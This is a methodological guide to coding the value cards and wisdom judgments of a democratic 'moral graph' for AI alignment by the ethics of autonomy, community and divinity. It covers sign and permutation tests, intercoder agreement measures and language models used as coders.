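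Adding a separate care category changes the coding most. It takes in the four mixed lines about care, and also the three autonomy lines and the one community line that were already clear. This would suit a study of how people want AI systems to care for users. It would be a poor choice for comparing a moral graph with the interview studies, which counted care under autonomy and community. It would also combine voluntary kindness with dutiful help, which Miller found important to distinguish.

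For a moral graph, the best solution is to split the weight of lines that clearly express two ethics and to mark every line about welfare. The mark doesn't move a line to another category, so the results remain comparable with the interview studies. In the example, autonomy keeps its 50%, but half of that comes from welfare and half from choice, rights and the other autonomy concerns. Readers worried about individualism can then look at the 25% that isn't about welfare, and readers interested in care can add up the marked lines to get the same 40% that a separate category would give.

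## Coding a wisdom judgment

Coding the cards shows which ethics appear in a moral graph. Coders also have to classify the wisdom judgments, because the suspicion about the American graph concerns the arrows that represent them.

A coder can classify four parts of a wisdom judgment: the context, the card that the person in the story once chose by, the card they choose by now, and the story. Participants supplied the values on the cards, but GPT-4 worded them and supplied the context and the story. Coders should therefore keep the four codes separate. If they use the story to decide what a card means, they will count GPT-4's interpretation of the card as the participants' own.

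### The order of coding

Coders first code the cards one at a time, in random order, and finish all of them before looking at any arrow. A coder who knew which card had won might expect it to be about autonomy and code doubtful lines that way. Seeing the two cards side by side could affect the codes even with the result hidden, because a card about discipline looks more like one about obedience when it is next to a card about curiosity than it does alone. Each card keeps the same code in every upgrade it belongs to.

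The Meaning Alignment Institute gives "when the user is in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make" as examples of contexts. Both describe an individual's situation, and a card about what a daughter owes her parents may seem less wise there than in a context like "when a parent can no longer live alone" (an invented example). If most contexts are about the user's own needs and choices, autonomy cards have an advantage before anyone votes.

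The coder reads the story last because it reveals the direction of the arrow. The coder then records what the two values supposedly have in common and which ethic that belongs to, without changing the codes for the cards.

### From discipline to curiosity

Klingefjord and colleagues print all four parts of the upgrade from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The upgrade's context is "When motivation is an issue". The table applies the ground rule to both cards as an illustration.

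| Line | Ground code |
|---|---|
| **"Inspiring Discipline"** | |
| Examples of discipline that can inspire the user | Too little information |
| Role models that embody discipline | Too little information |
| Strategies for instilling discipline | Too little information |
| Sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions | Autonomy |
| **"Igniting Curiosity"** | |
| Moments when the user's eyes light up with interest | Autonomy |
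| Signs of genuine curiosity in the user | Too little information |
| Opportunities to guide the user towards their passions | Autonomy |

"Igniting Curiosity" is an autonomy card because two of its lines concern what an individual enjoys and cares about. "Inspiring Discipline" has only one codable line, which is too few to give it a main ethic, so a strict coder would leave this upgrade out of the count.

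A less strict coder could decide what discipline is for, but there are two plausible answers. Jensen lists self-moderation as a community virtue, and a parent may want a child to learn discipline because a family needs everyone to do their share. Three of the card's four lines would then belong to community, and the upgrade would move from community to autonomy. But the card also mentions achievement. If discipline matters because it helps a person achieve things, it serves an autonomy goal, and the upgrade stays within autonomy.

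GPT-4's output settled the question before anyone voted. Preparing the story required a statement of what both values were really about, and GPT-4 generated "a sense of achievement and personal growth". Achievement appears in one of the four lines about discipline, and personal growth appears on neither card. The output then gave the reason that curiosity can drive growth and achievement better than discipline alone, and it replaced the strategies for instilling discipline with guiding users towards their passions.

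In the finished story, the narrator sticks to routines and feels exhausted, until a conversation with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy reading. The story has no parent, child or homework in it, although the cards came from the question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. A strict parent could easily agree that this narrator became wiser and still believe that children should do their homework whether or not it interests them. We can't infer from the vote what such a parent thinks of discipline as a duty, because that idea isn't in the story.

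This problem probably affects many upgrades, because GPT-4 has to name one thing that both values are about. A coder who went by the stories would therefore find very few moves between ethics. The story codes are more useful for a separate count of how often a story gives a community or divinity card an autonomy purpose, and how often it gives an autonomy card a community or divinity purpose. If the first were common and the second rare, GPT-4 would be restating the cards in terms of autonomy.

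### The religious branch

"Faith-anchored personal growth" won the branch that contains "Religious Adherence". A branch can include several upgrades, and a coder should code each one, not just the cards at the two ends. Even a direct comparison between these two cards would be hard to classify.

Both cards are about faith, so the judgment would count as a move within divinity under the topic rule. The participant behind "Religious Adherence" gave mostly divinity reasons in the interview, and the winning card emphasises personal conscience, so a coder who used the interview might see a move from divinity towards autonomy. If respect for the user's own beliefs counts as autonomy, "Religious Adherence" was already an autonomy card. "Religious Adherence" has only one codable line under the ground rule, so the comparison would be excluded.

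Klingefjord and colleagues also present the 89% who found their card's place in the graph fair as people who endorsed the winning value over their own. But a participant can find the placement fair without thinking the winning value is wiser. The figure covers the whole graph, so it may not hold for the religious branch.

Some believers may also object to the idea that a wiser value makes the old one unnecessary. Jensen and McKenzie describe religious conservatives as committed to an authority that is independent of human experience and has revealed a definitive moral code. Religious liberals are more likely to think that moral truth can change and progress. A conservative might therefore reject any story in which someone stops needing scripture, whatever replaces it, and this objection would appear in the data only as a "no".

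But stories of moral growth can also lead towards God. The participant behind "Religious Adherence" described their own move from putting themselves first in college to a more mature faith, which is a shift from autonomy towards divinity. GPT-4 wrote the stories from the cards, and this card doesn't mention the change, so participants had no chance to vote on it.

### Counting the moves

Once every card has a code, the researcher can put the upgrades in a table, with the less wise card's ethic in the rows and the wiser card's ethic in the columns. In an invented example, 20 of a graph's 100 upgrades involve a card without a main ethic, and the table shows the other 80.

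| From | To autonomy | To community | To divinity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 30 | 9 | 2 | 41 |
| Community | 21 | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| Divinity | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 56 | 18 | 6 | 80 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the 41 moves that stay within one ethic. The other 39 cross from one ethic to another, and the researcher compares them in opposite pairs, such as the 21 moves from community to autonomy and the 9 from autonomy to community.

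The column totals are misleading. Participants judged an autonomy card wiser in 56 of the 80 upgrades, but in 30 of these the other card was also an autonomy card, which shows only that the graph has many autonomy cards.

The table also gives every upgrade the same weight, but the ranking that would guide a model does not. Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning cards with PageRank, a web page ranking algorithm that passes support along the arrows. If participants judge card A wiser than card B, and card D wiser than card A, the votes for A also help D. A graph could therefore have equal numbers of moves in both directions and still have an autonomy card at the top of every branch. The researcher should report the ethics of the winning cards next to the table.

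### Testing for chance

A sign test checks whether a split of 21 to 9 is more than luck. It assumes that each of the 30 moves between autonomy and community was equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, a split of 21 to 9 or more extreme, in either direction, would occur about 4.3% of the time. For 20 to 10, the figure is 9.9%. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is therefore significant only if at least 21 of the 30 moves go the same way.

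The test is much weaker when there are few moves. With ten, at least nine have to go the same way for the result to be significant, and with five or fewer, even a unanimous result isn't significant. In the invented table, all seven moves between autonomy and divinity would have to go the same way, so the 5 to 2 split is not significant.

The test can also miss a real but moderate tendency. If each move had a 60% chance of going towards autonomy, 30 moves would reach the threshold only about 18% of the time. Failing to reach it is therefore poor evidence that a graph is balanced. A researcher who tests all three pairs of ethics also has three chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the threshold for 30 moves from 21 to 22.

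A more serious problem is that upgrades share cards, so they are not independent. With 100 upgrades among 85 cards, the average card in the American graph belongs to more than two, and a popular one may belong to many more. Suppose one very well-written autonomy card is compared with 12 community cards and wins every time. The sign test treats this as 12 separate results, with a probability of about 0.05% by chance, but it may only show that people liked this card.

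The researcher can allow for this by reshuffling the directions of the arrows in a way that respects shared cards:

1. Keep all the cards, their codes and the links between them, but remove the directions.
2. Give each card a random score.
3. Point every arrow towards the card with the higher score, and count the moves between the ethics.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and see how often the count is at least as one-sided as the real one.

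In each reshuffle, a card that happens to get a high score wins most of its comparisons, as a popular card would. In the example, each of the 13 cards is equally likely to get the highest score. The autonomy card therefore has a 1 in 13 chance of winning all 12 comparisons and the same chance of losing all 12, so a result this extreme occurs about 15% of the time. Twelve wins by a single card are thus weak evidence about its ethic, whereas 12 wins by different autonomy cards, each against a different community card, would be as strong as the sign test suggests.

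Random scores also never produce a circle of arrows, which suits the American graph because it had only one small circle. But this method treats a card as equally wise in every context. If some cards win in one context and lose in another, the researcher can draw new scores for each context and report both results.

### Votes that leave no arrow

The published upgrades include only the stories that participants accepted. To interpret the upgrades, a researcher also needs to know how many stories participants saw in each direction.

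Suppose participants judged 60 stories about moving from community to autonomy and 20 about moving from autonomy to community, and half the stories of each kind were accepted by a majority. The graph would have 30 arrows towards autonomy and 10 towards community, which would easily pass the sign test. But participants would have been equally willing to accept both kinds of move, and the whole difference would come from how many stories of each kind they were shown.

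The "no" and "not sure" votes are part of the result. A "no" isn't a vote for the opposite move, since the participant may think the two values are unrelated, both are equally wise, or the story is unconvincing. A new trial should bring back the more detailed answers listed in the 2023 report.

The graph also has no arrows for contested pairs. The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped a pair if a substantial minority favoured the opposite direction, or if the answers had high entropy (were spread over many options). This is sensible for a graph meant to guide a model. But if believers and non-believers split over the pairs that involve divinity, those pairs would be the most likely to be dropped, and the remaining arrows would make the participants look more united than they were.

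Participants never saw most of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 cards. Many of those pairs would make no sense as upgrades, but the software selected which ones to show. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, by the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes the original design, in which participants are asked about a pair only if the prompts and embeddings find a card that might be "more comprehensive" than another. A researcher should keep a list of the pairs that the software considered and rejected, since participants can't choose a community card as the wiser one if the model never proposes one in that role.

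### Three causes of a one-way result

A surplus of moves towards autonomy could come from the participants' views, the model's choice of pairs and stories, or the coding rule. All three can affect the same graph.

To check whether the votes reflect participants' views, the researcher can compare how different groups voted on the same pairs. In *Habits of the heart revisited*, older adults relied less on autonomy than young adults did, and in the study by Jensen and McKenzie, evangelicals relied less on it than mainline Protestants did. If the votes express similar views, older and evangelical participants should accept fewer moves towards autonomy. The comparison has to use the same pairs because participants saw stories close to their own cards, and it has to pool many pairs because each has only a few votes. A new trial would also need to ask participants about their religion.

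If all the groups vote alike, they may agree about what is wise, or the stories may have persuaded everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues see some persuasion as an advantage, because people in a deliberation learn from each other's reasons, and 70.3% of their participants said they had learned something about other people's values. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway a vote. Some influence is plausible. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of 53 mostly young adults, reports effects that outlast the conversation, and a story could change a vote cast immediately after reading even if its effect were brief.

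The best check on the stories is to reverse them. GPT-4 could write about someone who follows every new interest, finishes nothing, and discovers that discipline leads to greater achievement. Half the participants would read this story and half the original. If 80% accept the move to curiosity and 20% accept the move to discipline, the arrow reflects participants' views. If about 70% accept each, the arrow's direction depends on which story GPT-4 wrote. The prompts for generating the stories are public, so this experiment would mainly require new participants.

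Reversing the stories doesn't remove a bias that affects both versions, such as a tendency to describe every value in terms of personal growth. Models may well have a secular bias. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes an evaluation of 27 language models on 150 questions about topics such as grief and marriage, and points out that never mentioning religion can make secularism the default. The evaluation covered answers to users, not stories about values, so it only suggests that the stories might have the same bias. To test this, a researcher could have several models write the stories, or use changes that participants describe in their own interviews, which Klingefjord and colleagues suggest as a future replacement for generated stories.

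To check the coding rule without collecting new votes, the researcher recodes the doubtful cards under each reasonable rule, fills in the table again and repeats the test. Cards with many upgrades matter most, because recoding one can change how several upgrades are counted. Suppose that in the invented table, one card about discipline accounts for six of the 21 moves from community to autonomy. If coders decide that discipline is about achievement, those six become moves within autonomy, and the 21 to 9 split becomes 15 to 9. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 31% of the time.

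## Measuring agreement among human coders

If a single card about discipline can change a 21 to 9 split to 15 to 9, readers need to know whether another coder would have read that card the same way. At least two people should code the cards independently, and the researcher should report how well their codes match.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the percentage of cards to which two coders gave the same code:

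**Percentage agreement = cards with the same code ÷ all cards**

Percent agreement can be high by chance. Suppose two coders don't read the cards, and each puts a random 90% of them under autonomy and the rest under community. Both will choose autonomy for about 81% of the cards and community for about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%.

Cohen's kappa, which UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) lists among the most popular measures for two coders, corrects for this:

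**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

The researcher calculates chance agreement by multiplying, for each code, the share of cards the first coder gave it by the share the second coder gave it, and then adding up the results. The two careless coders get a kappa of about 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and coders who agree less often than chance get a negative kappa.

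Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

**Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

Alpha calculates expected disagreement from all the coders' pooled codes, so it works for any number of coders. It also works when some coders skip some texts, which is one reason *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of cancelling and moral values, used it. For numerical scores, alpha can count small disagreements less than large ones by squaring the difference. Two coders who give a card autonomy shares of 50% and 100% then count as disagreeing a quarter as much as two who give it 0% and 100%.

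| What the coders produce | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| One code per line, two coders | Kappa |
| One code per line, three or more coders or missing codes | Alpha |
| Several ethics per line or card | Kappa or alpha for each ethic, as a yes-or-no question |
| The share of each ethic on a card | Alpha for numerical scores |

Yes-or-no questions also spare coders the difficult judgment of which ethic is dominant in a value card, because the card's main ethic follows from the codes of its lines. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, report that their coders agreed well enough on whether a moral concern was present in a text, but far less on which concern was dominant.

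### Why divinity needs its own figure

In an invented example, two coders assign a main ethic to each of 85 cards. The rows show the first coder's choices, and the columns show the second coder's.

| | Autonomy | Community | Divinity | No main ethic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 40 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| Community | 3 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Divinity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No main ethic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
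| Total | 44 | 24 | 4 | 13 | 85 |

The coders agree on 75 of the 85 cards (88%), and the overall kappa is .81, which most researchers would find satisfactory. But the result looks different when the researcher treats each ethic as a separate yes-or-no question.

| Ethic | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 91% | .81 |
| Community | 91% | .77 |
| Divinity | 95% | .48 |

Divinity has the highest percentage agreement and by far the lowest kappa. Both coders mark 2 cards as divinity, each marks 2 more alone, and neither marks the other 79, so they agree on 81 of 85 cards, or 95.3%. But because each coder marks only 4 cards, two people each marking 4 cards at random would agree 91.0% of the time. Kappa is (.953 − .910) ÷ (1 − .910), or about .48.

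The low figure reflects a real problem. Both coders would report the same total for divinity, about 5% of the cards, but half of the cards that one coder assigns to divinity would differ from the other's. This matters a great deal for counting the arrows, because a move into or out of divinity depends on which cards have that code.

The figure is also unstable. Kappa would have been .65 if the second coder had marked one more of the first coder's divinity cards, and .26 if the second coder had missed one of the two shared cards. Kappa is 0 when only one coder uses a category, and undefined when neither does. *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) includes a table of earlier studies, one of which analyzed children's television and had an alpha of 0 for both authority and purity because at least one coder had marked them absent everywhere.

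A category that is easy to code can hide the problem further. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to show that adding a category for missing data can inflate kappa. In the invented example, the coders agree completely about which 13 cards have no main ethic. Without those cards, the overall kappa falls from .81 to .73. A project should therefore report agreement on whether a line is codable separately from agreement on the ethic of the lines that both coders found codable.

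Some measures, such as the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1, give higher figures than kappa for rare categories. For a yes-or-no question, PABAK is twice the percentage agreement minus 1. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, cites a study of personality disorders in which AC1 was more reliable than kappa, especially for rare diagnoses. In the divinity example, PABAK is .91 and AC1 is .95.

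PABAK and AC1 would be misleading here, because they give coders a lot of credit for agreeing that most cards are not about divinity. If each coder marked four cards as divinity and they had none in common, PABAK would still be .81 and AC1 would be .90. It is better to report kappa with the raw counts (2 cards marked by both coders, 2 by each coder alone, and 79 by neither), so that readers can see how little evidence there is.

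### How many cards to code twice

Researchers often have a second coder check only a fifth of the material, as Jensen and McKenzie did with their interviews and Conry-Murray and colleagues did when coding 956 psychology articles. A fifth of the Presbyterian interviews was 24 interviews, with about 360 moral reasons, whereas a fifth of the American moral graph is only 17 cards, with about 60 lines.

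Suppose two coders agree on 15 of those 17 cards, which is again 88%. With the same mix of codes as before, kappa is .81, but its 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about .57 to 1, so the coders' agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect.

Seventeen cards are far too few to measure agreement on divinity. In the example, the two coders marked only six cards as divinity between them, and they agreed on two of those. A random sample of 17 would contain none of the six about 25% of the time. It would miss both of the agreed cards about 64% of the time, and kappa for divinity could not then be above 0, however good the coders were.

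A pilot study of religious texts had a similarly wide margin of error. In *Episcopal measure of faith tradition*, Koenig, Meador and Hall describe a way of analysing people's narratives that could eventually sort respondents into theological traditions, rather than the three ethics. Their test among Episcopalians gave a kappa of .74, with a lower 95% confidence limit of .47. On a common scale that Halpin reproduces, .74 is "substantial" agreement and .47 is only "moderate". The pilot was encouraging, as they say, but it could not establish whether agreement was substantial or moderate.

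The number of texts to code twice should depend on the precision a project needs, as in AgreeStat's *Sample Size Calculations*. By a rough calculation for the invented example, estimating the overall kappa to within ±.1 would take about 100 cards, and estimating the kappa for divinity as precisely would take more than 2,000.

Two people should therefore code the whole American graph. This would take each of them less than six hours at one minute per line. The result would show exactly how far these two coders agreed on these cards, but would still be weak evidence of how well they recognise divinity in general.

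To learn that, the project needs more religious texts. Hoover and colleagues had a similar problem because few tweets express any given moral concern. For each topic, they had a program pick the 500 tweets most strongly associated with each concern, then added others at random. A card project could likewise have its coders sort an extra set in which a third of the cards are religious. It should report this result separately, because kappa depends on how common a category is, and a set with many religious cards will usually produce a higher kappa than the graph.

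### Agreement on short moral texts

Most of the evidence on coding short moral texts comes from studies that use the moral foundations instead of the three ethics. The foundation closest to divinity is purity, also called sanctity.

Agreement can be very poor. Weber and colleagues asked several groups of students to name the main moral foundation in political news articles. The average kappa between two coders was .13 among students who had an hour of online training, and only slightly higher, at .20, among those who took a year-long honours seminar on the theory and practised every week. In one typical pair, both students coded the same 126 articles. One chose sanctity once and the other chose it six times, but never for the same article.

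Weber and colleagues suspect that many published agreement figures are too high because coders talk to each other and gradually adapt to each other's expectations. They also call news a worst case, since journalists try to report without moralising. A value card is written to state a value, so its coders should agree more than coders of news do.

The Twitter corpus has 35,108 tweets on seven topics, such as the #MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. At least three trained undergraduates coded each tweet, and they could mark several concerns. Care had a higher kappa (in a version for more than two coders) than purity, at .44 compared with .16, but a lower PABAK, at .63 compared with .91. The published table gives the same figures for the whole corpus and for the hurricane tweets, so they may describe only the hurricane tweets, but kappa for purity was no higher than .28 on any topic. *Learning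 Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reanalysed the corpus and found purity in only 9.3% of the individual annotations, compared with 20.4% for care. Agreement was lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

Newer studies show a similar gap in agreement between categories. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports human coders' kappa as .90 for care, .66 for authority and .64 for proportionality, with lower agreement on equality, loyalty and purity. If this pattern holds for the three ethics, coders will agree most on the welfare part of autonomy and least on divinity, and one overall figure would again hide the difference.

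In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students in political science repeated 14 yes-or-no coding tasks from published studies, with 100 texts each. They deliberately did not practise together or discuss difficult cases. Agreement varied widely between tasks, with alpha ranging from .87 for negative campaigning to −.02 for emotive rhetoric. For moral rhetoric, alpha was .46, although pairs of coders agreed on an average of 85% of the texts. In four tasks with a rare category, pairs agreed more than 85% of the time but alpha stayed below .45.

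Coders who discuss their work reach much higher agreement. For *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), two people coded 1,067 Portuguese tweets, many of them hateful, for ten moral categories. After a round of discussion, which cleared up misunderstandings and raised the scores, kappa was above .60 for every category, including purity, and above .80 for some. These scores therefore don't show how well the two agreed when working alone.

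Experience may matter too, despite what Weber and colleagues found. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people judged whether texts contained moralizing, defined as using moral language to press a demand or claim. The student assistants, who had a few months of experience, found it in 23–24% of the texts, while the experts found it in 38% on average. Agreement was also higher among the experts than in any other pairing. The experts may have learned to see what beginners miss, or come to share a broader definition that the written instructions don't fully convey.

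Long interviews usually produce better agreement. Coders in the Presbyterian study reached a kappa of .84 for the three ethics. Weber and colleagues' table includes a study of 128 religious interviews, with alphas between .76 and .86 for the moral foundations. Purity had the highest alpha, which suggests that coders can recognise religious concerns when people talk about them at length.

But there are differences besides length. Purity was presumably common in the religious interviews, which makes a high alpha easier to reach, and one of the coders had worked closely with an author to develop the rating system. The Presbyterian kappa also doesn't cover agreement on how to divide speech into separate reasons. *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data* explains that short written answers don't need to be divided this way.

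A direct test would have two coders code a set of cards from the moral graph and two others, with the same training, code the interviews behind those cards. If kappa were .5 for the cards and .8 for the interviews, most of the disagreement about the cards would come from what they leave out, and more training would not remove that disagreement.

### Coders from different backgrounds

The coders' own beliefs could affect how they read a card. In their coding guide, Hoover and colleagues discuss a message that calls what is happening with abortion "reprehensible". The concern was probably women's rights, which belongs to fairness, if the writer was a secular liberal, but it may have been purity if the writer was a conservative Christian. A coder who doesn't know the writer has to guess, and may choose whichever reading seems natural to them.

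Hoover and colleagues describe 13 coders for the Twitter corpus (Ren and colleagues count 23 in the data), all undergraduates at one university. Ten of the 13 were at least slightly liberal. On a scale from 0 to 5, the group rated the importance of care at 3.67 on average and purity at only 1.46. Low agreement on purity might therefore be due as much to these students as to the tweets.

Weber and colleagues compared 9,869 pairs of coders and found slightly higher agreement between people with similar political attitudes and between people of the same gender. Having similar moral priorities made a difference only for fairness. All their predictors together, including how difficult the articles were, explained only 5.6% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

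Choosing coders by demographic group may not produce a variety of moral outlooks. *That is Unacceptable* found no significant relationship between its coders' demographic traits and their moral priorities. Moral differences seem larger across world regions. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of what people find offensive, divided its participants into six groups by their answers to a moral questionnaire. The group that endorsed every kind of moral concern came mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries, while the group that endorsed them least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese cultural sphere.

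Neither result shows how such people would apply the three ethics to a card. The closest evidence is the sorting study by Rozin and colleagues, in which American and Japanese students usually favoured the same ethic.

A project could test this on value cards with two coders from each of several backgrounds, for example secular Americans, American evangelicals and Indian Hindus. All the coders would apply the same rules to the same cards. Having two coders per background would let the researcher compare agreement within backgrounds to agreement between them, which helps separate religious differences from personal ones. If kappa were about .7 both within and between backgrounds, background would matter little. If it were .7 within and .4 between, the codes would depend on the coder's background, and a count of the arrows by secular Americans alone would be open to the same objection as the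 graph.

### Error or information

Many researchers treat disagreement as an error that better rules and training should remove, and Nakamura and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. For one of their tasks, identifying remarks about an adversary's domestic politics, they wrote clearer definitions, made the rules for inclusion and exclusion more explicit, and added guidance for mixed cases. When the three coders coded the same texts again, alpha rose from about .27 to .64. Seeing the texts a second time may explain some of this large gain.

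Others think disagreement contains information about the text. Hoover and colleagues argue that consensus among some group of people is the nearest thing to an objective standard for a moral code. Low consensus among trained coders may then mean that the link between a text and a category is weak, and training them until they agree would only hide this. Hoover and colleagues tell researchers to stop short of "fabricating agreement".

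Ren and colleagues tested whether the disagreements in the Twitter corpus follow a pattern. They trained one model to predict codes from the text alone, and another that also learned each coder's habits. The average score for predicting an individual's codes rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100, with the largest gain for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9. If coders disagreed only because of random slips, knowing who had coded a tweet would not have helped. But the result doesn't show that every reading was reasonable, because a coder who had misunderstood the definition of purity would be predictable too.

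Some disagreements over value cards come from coding mistakes, and others come from ambiguity in the cards. A coder who puts a card under autonomy because "ChatGPT should help the user" has broken a coding rule, and the code should change. But two careful coders could follow every rule and still disagree about whether speaking from the heart, on the "Embodied Authenticity" card, counts as self-expression. Forcing them to agree would make the card look clearer than it is.

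Majority votes hide such cases. Hoover and colleagues counted a concern as present if at least half of a tweet's coders marked it. Of the #MeToo labels that came from an even number of coders, 63% were ties, so half of the coders had not marked the concern. A card project should keep the individual codes and count the arrows three times, once with each of the two coders' original codes and once with the codes they agreed on after discussion. If the surplus of moves towards autonomy appears in all three counts, the coders' disagreements don't explain it.

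### A procedure for two coders

1. **Train on other material.** The coders practise on texts from outside the graph and discuss their mistakes. At least one of them should have had no part in writing the rules. Halpin considers agreement figures appropriate only if they show that outsiders can apply the codebook, not just the team that wrote it.
2. **Fix the test in advance.** The researcher decides which measures to report and when training ends. Conry-Murray and colleagues use the term "kappa-hacking" for misleading reports of agreement, and their simulations show that repeated testing inflates kappa. If a pair has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three.
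3. **Code everything twice, blind.** Both coders work through all 85 cards alone, in different random orders, without seeing each other's codes.
4. **Calculate agreement before any discussion.** The researcher reports kappa and the raw counts for each ethic, and a separate kappa for whether a line is codable.
5. **Discuss the differences.** Each coder explains their code by pointing to the wording of the card and to a rule. Halpin warns that the more senior or more insistent person often wins such discussions, so coders should be free to leave a line unresolved.
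6. **Record every disagreement.** The record contains the line, both original codes, the reasons, the outcome, and whether the cause was a slip, an unclear rule or an ambiguous card. If the coders change a rule, they recode every line it affects, including those on which they had agreed.

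## Language models as coders

The code sheet for human coders can also serve as instructions for a language model. The model can apply several rival rules to every card in a graph, which few projects could hire enough people to do. But it may choose the same codes as people for the wrong reasons, and in this case it would be coding text that another language model wrote.

### Setting up an automatic coder

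In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether language models follow the codebooks of three political science projects, which cover American protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. They recommend splitting each category's entry into fixed parts that both people and models can read. The table splits the entry for the community code this way, with invented examples.

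| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Community |
| Definition | The line matters because of a duty to others, or the customs, interests or welfare of a group. |
| Clarification | A duty to a relative counts, even if only one person benefits. |
| Negative clarification | Helping someone for that person's own sake is Autonomy, even if they are a relative. |
| Positive example | "CHOICES that honour what one owes to one's grandparents" |
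| Negative example | "MOMENTS when a lonely neighbour needs company" is Autonomy, because it concerns one individual's well-being. |

The prompt should contain the entries for all five ground codes, since a coder needs to know the alternatives. Halterman and Keith point out that a drone strike fits one codebook's definition of assassination, so a coder who can't see the separate category for drone assassinations would choose the wrong code. The card follows the entries, with a mark on the line to code. Each card goes into a new conversation so that earlier cards can't influence the result.

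The model should give its reason before its label. A useful output format starts with the exact words on the card that state why the line matters, followed by the ground, the subcode and the code. If the card has no such words, the code must be "none" or "too little information". Software can check that the quoted words are on the card, which catches some made-up reasons. Halterman and Keith warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the label, but reading the explanations still helped them find errors.

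Other projects have set up value coders in ways that would suit cards. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), one model detects which of Schwartz's values are present in a text, and a second scores the text's stance on them. A card coder could likewise first check whether a line states a ground, then decide which ethic the ground belongs to. The prompt in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) defines each of 19 values and allows two labels only when a sentence clearly expresses both values. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which a value gets a 3 if the text mentions it but it plays no significant role in the reasoning. Only values that score 4 or higher count. A line that mentions religion without a religious ground would get a 3, so this scale separates the topic code from the ground code.

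Subcodes may help a model less than they help people. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, asked four open models to name the three most prominent Schwartz values in each of 12 two-hour interviews from China, which six experts had also coded. A prompt that imitated the experts by starting from 58 narrow values and combining them into ten broad ones did worse than the other prompts on most measures. A project should therefore test its prompt with and without Jensen's 44 subcodes.

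The researcher runs the same prompt several times and records how often each code comes up. A line that gets the same code in only three of five runs needs human review. A model can also repeat a wrong code in all five runs, so agreement between runs shows only that it is consistent. In the Chinese interviews, one model's answers varied less across prompts than the experts' answers varied from one another. Kostina and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence.

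Several models can also vote on how to code a statement. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), five models separately matched survey questions to Schwartz's values, and the majority decided. Kostina and colleagues found that combining three models improved the match with the experts by about 6 to 10 points out of 100, depending on the measure. But voting can't correct an error that all the models share, and all four of their models chose Security far more often than the experts did.

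### How well models match people

No published study appears to have tested language models on coding text by the three ethics. The nearest evidence comes from tests on coding text by moral foundations, which include sanctity (or purity), and by Schwartz's values.

In the largest comparison, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), three models coded more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages for the moral foundations. Nearly 700 people had already coded the same texts. Because the people often disagreed, the researchers estimated statistically how reliable each coder was and which code was most probably correct. Judged by these estimates, the models typically ranked in the top quarter of coders. For sanctity in tweets, Claude Sonnet 4 had a balanced accuracy of 90%, compared with 67% for the average person. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates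 for texts that express the category and texts that don't.

The same two researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), which used the same tweets and Reddit comments. They counted a text as sanctity if even one coder had marked it that way. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's errors on sanctity in both studies.

| Texts | What counts as sanctity | Sanctity texts missed | Other texts wrongly marked |
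|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | The most probable code | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| Tweets | Any coder's mark | 64.6% | 9.5% |
| Reddit comments | The most probable code | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Reddit comments | Any coder's mark | 69.5% | 6.4% |

The different standards probably explain most of the gap. If one coder's mark is enough, the sanctity category includes many texts that only one coder marked, and a model that marks only the clear cases will miss them. In the invented example of 85 cards, both human coders marked two cards as divinity, and six cards were marked by at least one coder. A model that found only the two shared cards would miss none of the divinity cards if both coders must agree, but four of the six if one mark is enough. A project therefore has to choose its standard before it tests a model.

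Even the better figures would be a problem for a graph with little divinity. If 50 of 1,000 lines expressed divinity and the model made errors at the rates in the first row, it would find 46 of the 50 but also wrongly mark 116 other lines. Only 28% of its divinity labels would be correct.

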